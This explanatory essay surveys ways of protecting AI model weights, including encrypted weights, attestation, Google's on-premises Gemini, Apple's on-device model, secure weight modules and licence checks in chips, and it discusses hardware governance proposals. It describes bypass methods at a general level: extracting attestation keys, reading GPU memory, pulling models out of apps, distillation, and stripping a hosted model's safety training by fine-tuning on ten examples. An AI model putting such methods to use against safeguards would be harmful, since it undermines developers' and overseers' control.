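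## Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer can send out weights that are useless on any machine it hasn't approved. Unlike a ban on possessing the model, this doesn't depend on the police finding the file. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its premises. Through a technique called confidential computing, the customer's machine decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. This is the closest match to a PSP game, because Sony encrypted its game discs for the PSP to decrypt.

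Encryption stops a developer's weights from running on machines the developer hasn't approved. The PSP's signature check instead kept unapproved programs off Sony's machines. Encryption is more useful to a model developer than a signature check, because the developer rarely makes the computers that run its models and can't control what else they run.

### From the key in the chip to the running model

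Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, describe how a phone or laptop can receive a protected model. In outline, the whole process is:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, where ordinary software can't read it.
2. The protected area sends the developer a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. This is attestation.
3. The developer's server checks the report. If the device passes, the server and the protected area establish a key, and the device downloads the encrypted weights.
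4. The protected area decrypts the weights so that the model can run.
5. When the power goes off, the protected memory loses the key and the readable weights. An encrypted file may stay on the disk, but it is useless without the key.

The signature matters because the owner controls the operating system and could make it report anything. Without the chip's secret key, the owner can't sign a false report.

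*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) presents a design for small devices whose main processor and AI accelerator share memory. To show the danger of sharing memory, Naskar ran three small models on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact Nvidia computer. A program with administrator rights copied all their weights from memory, byte for byte, without exploiting any security flaw.

Tessera keeps only encrypted weights in the shared memory. Each device has its own pair of keys. The manufacturer burns the private key into fuses on the chip, and only a secure enclave, a small isolated part of the chip, can use it. The public key goes into a certificate that identifies the device.

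The developer encrypts the weights with a separate model key, a random 256-bit number. To license the model to a device, it puts the model key into a small package that only that device can open:

package = Encrypt(device's public key, model key + fingerprint of the approved app)

The fingerprint is a hash of the certificate used to sign the app's code, and it stops a different app from using the package. When the approved app starts, the operating system passes the package to the enclave. The enclave opens it, compares the app with the fingerprint and, if they match, loads the model key into a decryption engine between the shared memory and the accelerator. The engine decrypts 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator fetches them, so readable weights exist only in the accelerator's on-chip memory. Before another program can use the accelerator, the hardware wipes that memory and clears the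 key.

Under this arrangement, the device does not need to contact the developer again. This suits users who work offline, but the developer has no routine way to revoke their access to the model.

Decryption could slow the model badly, so the engine starts work while the memory is still fetching the weights. It knows the memory address as soon as the accelerator makes a request, and it uses that address and the model key to generate a stream of random-looking bits. When the encrypted weights arrive, it combines them with the stream to recover the originals. On the Xavier, Naskar measured 16.8 nanoseconds for generating the stream and 43.2 for the fetch. Doing one after the other would give 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 16.8), or 72%, of the normal speed. Overlapping them should keep it at about 98.5%.

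Each address needs its own stream. Suppose the engine used the same stream *K* for two pieces of a model, *M*₁ and *M*₂. An attacker could combine the two encrypted pieces, and the stream would cancel out:

(*M*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*M*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂

The operation ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. Some models contain long runs of zeros, and if *M*₂ is all zeros, the attacker gets *M*₁, the unencrypted weights. Naskar's published formula seems incomplete because it gives each 64-byte piece one counter, but the cipher produces only 16 bytes from each counter. A real chip would also have to number the four parts of each piece.

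Nobody has made such a chip yet, and the speeds are projections from tests on existing processors. The design keeps the weights secret but doesn't guarantee that they are unaltered. Someone who could write to the shared memory could change the model by flipping bits in the encrypted weights, and Naskar considers this the most urgent gap to close. However, an attacker who can't read the weights would probably damage the model rather than cleanly remove a safeguard.

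### Gemini on customers' own premises

Google already distributes a leading model in a similar way. In April 2025, it announced that Gemini, its main family of hosted models, would run on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud (Shirodkar, 2025). Customers can choose a connected version or an "air-gapped" one with no link to the internet. By August, the air-gapped version was generally available and the connected one was in preview, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

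The connected version gives Google a lot of control. Google Cloud requires the customer to buy a Dell server with exactly specified parts, including eight Nvidia H200 processors, and to give Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose contents the rest of the server can't access. The server must keep proving to Google over the internet that these machines and their software are intact. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it is restored.

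Google could presumably withdraw the model by refusing the server's reports. Sony could not withdraw a PSP game that someone had bought. The arrangement also makes the model less reliable for the customer, because a broken internet connection stops it from working even though it runs in the customer's own building.

Cirrascale (2026), an American cloud company, offers Gemini on both connected and air-gapped servers. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that it is "completely outside of Google" (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*). According to the company, the model is held in memory and never on a hard drive, and if anyone breaks into the machine, it turns itself off and the model is gone (Network World, *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models*, 2026).

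A disconnected server would then need a way to get its model back after a power cut. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to carry the platform's software in on a portable drive. Taken literally, Cirrascale's description means someone must also bring the model in again. Perhaps an encrypted copy stays nearby, and only the key and the readable weights disappear. That would protect the model just as well.

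Google can't apply its 30-minute rule to a server that never connects to Google. It can withhold updates and support. It could also issue a licence that expires unless renewed, and the server could check that licence offline. Until the licence expired, a customer could keep using a version that Google had withdrawn everywhere else.

Google also can't read customers' requests to look for misuse, though it can with an ordinary hosted model. NVIDIA explains that its confidential computing keeps prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted while Gemini runs. Customers such as government departments want this secrecy. A filter could still help if Google put it inside the protected area, where the customer couldn't switch it off. This would overcome the weakness that Casper and colleagues found in external filters on open models.

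Letting customers fine-tune the model brings back some of the risk of tampering, even if they never see the weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. A provider that can see the training data might catch such tampering.

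### Apple's model inside the operating system

Apple distributes a much smaller model to far more people. Since September 2025, app developers have been able to use the roughly 3-billion-parameter language model that comes with Apple's operating systems. The app sends a request to the system, which runs the model and returns an answer, so the app never handles the weights. Apple's interface also applies safety filters to requests and answers.

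Developers can adapt the model by training LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers have to retrain their adapters whenever Apple updates the model. Apple's training kit includes model files, so Apple relies partly on its developer terms, as well as on the locks in its devices, to prevent copying.

| | Gemini, connected | Gemini, air-gapped | Apple's on-device model |
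|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Customers with a certified server | Customers with approved hardware | Owners of supported devices, and apps through the system |
| Who can modify it | Google, and customers only with Google's tools | The same | Apple, and developers who add adapters |
| What hinders copying | Encryption and attestation | Encryption, and loss of the model at power-off | The operating system and Apple's terms |
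| Who can withdraw it | Google, by refusing attestation | Google, if it supplied a licence that expires | Apple, on devices whose owners install updates |

Sony's position with PSP games was most like Apple's. Each company makes the device, writes its system software, approves what developers sell for it, and needs owners to install updates.

### How people get past the protection

Confidential computing is weak against physical attacks by someone who owns the machine. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CLOAKLM* that Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the graphics chip and blocks unauthorised programs from the chip's memory. But the weights sit in that memory unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long. Someone with the right equipment could read them. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights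 around the memory so that captured data is hard to reassemble. They say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They also report that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20% to response times and that most models run without it.

Attackers can also target attestation. In October 2025, a group including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel chips. With such a key, an attacker can make a false report look genuine, and the developer's server may then send the model key to an unprotected machine. The attack requires access to the server's memory hardware. Customers who rent a server in a guarded data centre seldom have that access, but those who keep the server on their own premises do. Sending Gemini to customers' buildings therefore exposes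 it to physical attacks, which the technology is worst at preventing.

Mao and colleagues explain that protected memory on phones is too small for large models, so many developers leave the weights in ordinary storage. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 1,468 phone apps that contained machine-learning models and found that 41% didn't protect the models at all. Using fairly simple methods, they extracted models from 66% of the apps that did.

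Amulet tries to work around the shortage of protected memory by disguising the weights. The protected area multiplies them by secret random numbers and sends the results to the phone's ordinary graphics processor. In a very simplified version, a weight of 6 disguised with a secret 5 becomes 30. The graphics processor multiplies 30 by an input of 2 to get 60, and the protected area divides by 5 to get the correct answer, 12. Real models need more complicated disguises, including for their inputs. Mao and colleagues tested models up to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that the protected versions took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones. That was still eight or nine times faster than running everything in the protected area. Researchers have already broken several earlier disguises, so a developer would be wise to let others attack this one before relying on it.

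Encrypting or disguising the weights does not stop distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the protected model's answers. The copy may be worse than the original, but the attacker can run it on unapproved hardware.

### A module built only for weights

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements in AI security, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. It places confidential computing fourth in importance and a "secure weight module" eighth. The module is a proposed device that would store a model's weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant case.

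The module would differ from today's confidential computing servers mainly in having fewer functions. Those servers still depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, and would only accept a request, run the model and return an answer. The factory or developer would write the weights once into a separate store, and fixed connections would carry them to the calculating circuits, with no route out of the module. If the case detected an attempt to open it, it would erase the contents.

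Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties. Such a proof is probably impossible for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. Banks and other companies already keep secret keys in hardware security modules, but those do simple calculations. The new module would need the computing power of a graphics processor inside the case.

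Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing the protection against state attackers would by itself take 18 months to four years. Distillation would still be possible. The module could make it harder by returning less information, for example only the most likely next words instead of a probability for every word, or by adding small random errors. Withholding too much information or adding too many errors would make the model worse for honest users.

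A state that wants to protect its most capable model from foreign spies might accept these drawbacks. For a company selling a general chatbot, ordinary hosting is probably cheaper and gives the company more control.

### Why this doesn't help once weights are public

All these methods depend on keeping the unencrypted weights secret from the start. If a developer publishes unencrypted weights and encrypts them later, people can keep using the original copies. Any processor with enough memory can run those copies without a key.

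A single leak would put even a model that has always been encrypted in the same position. If a developer sends the model to 100,000 phones and one owner extracts and publishes the weights, other people can use the published copy without breaking into the remaining phones, even if those phones are still secure.

Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* that companies sell models to the public in this form, with a licence tied to one device. They argue that users would save energy, keep their data at home and avoid paying for each request. As with open weights, the developer wouldn't see how people used the model. But users couldn't inspect the weights, alter them freely or pass them on, so an encrypted download lacks most of what researchers and small companies want from an open-weight model.

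A developer that wants people to study and rebuild its model must either give them readable weights or provide tools for working inside the protected area and decide in advance what those tools allow. Such tools would suit a hospital adapting a model to its notes better than a researcher trying a new kind of experiment.

### Putting the check into every AI chip

Weights that are already public could be controlled only if chip makers built a check into the chips that run them. A chip might run only models that carry an approved signature, as the PSP ran only games that Sony had signed. Gomes notes that Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a government would need to persuade only a few companies. But smaller open models also run on phones, laptops and gaming computers, and controlling those devices would require many more manufacturers to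 cooperate.

Existing chips would keep working without the check for years. If total AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the check, the older chips would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years. But that eighth would equal all the AI computing power in the world today, which is plenty for running today's open models.

Someone would also have to hold the signing keys, keep them secret for as long as the chips remained in use, and decide which models to approve. Sony lost control of the PS3's key even though it had only its own console to protect. A key accepted by every AI chip would be far more valuable to thieves and spies.

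#### The case for rules in hardware

Gomes argues that governments should put rules into hardware instead of restricting access to open weights. Most countries can't train leading models. By one count that Gomes cites, only 39 host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. Open weights let countries that can't train advanced models use and adapt them without sending their data abroad. If rich countries cut off access, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels or to providers elsewhere, where regulators see less.

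Chips are easier to control than files because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Gomes supports a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case. The guarantee processor would check how people use the chip. It could confirm, without revealing the data or the model, that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, for example. The people in charge could update the rules, and several countries could share control.

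A chip could hold a licence that it checks offline and that its owner renews from time to time, so not every chip would need a permanent internet connection. When the licence ran out, the chip could slow down instead of stopping. Gomes thinks manufacturers might accept such a system in return for fewer export limits, and compares the long changeover to the phasing out of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging gases.

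Gomes proposes requiring the new chips to keep signed records of training runs above a certain size, tie the most capable models to approved machines so that people can't copy them freely, and report regularly to a licensing body.

These rules are much better suited to controlling large projects than to preventing the misuse of open models. As Gomes acknowledges, removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation, so it would fall below any sensible threshold for recording a training run. A person making sexual images of a classmate needs only one graphics card, even an old one. The rule for the most capable models also fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because a model that runs only on approved machines is no longer an open-weight model in the usual sense.

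#### Objections about power, privacy and ownership

Gomes cites Jai Vipra's warning that a state could also use these hardware controls to watch or shut down any computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies it didn't favour. Vipra considers this likely because surveillance tools tend to gain new uses. Lennart Heim points out that even friendly countries may refuse to buy chips that a foreign government can switch off.

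Gomes takes these dangers seriously. The proposed remedies include requiring several parties to agree before anyone restricts a chip, keeping public records of every intervention, letting independent groups inspect those records, and making the rules expire unless governments renew them. Girish Sastry and colleagues have compared the requirement for several parties to agree to the controls on nuclear weapons, which need more than one person's authorisation. The remedies would help if governments accepted them, but no international body has these powers. A country with influence over the main chip makers could introduce its own version first and promise to share control later.

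A simpler objection is that people who buy a computer should be able to run their own programs on it. A chip that blocked only known bad models would be as easy to evade as a hosting site's block on exact copies. To be effective, the chip would have to block everything without an approved signature. A student's first neural network would then need approval, and so would every variant a researcher trained. Distinguishing AI models from games and scientific simulations would also be hard, because they use much of the same arithmetic.

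Skilled people would try to break such a lock. AI researchers and hobbyists would want to run their own software, as Steil thought most console hackers did, and people who wanted to use models to cause harm could also use any method they published.
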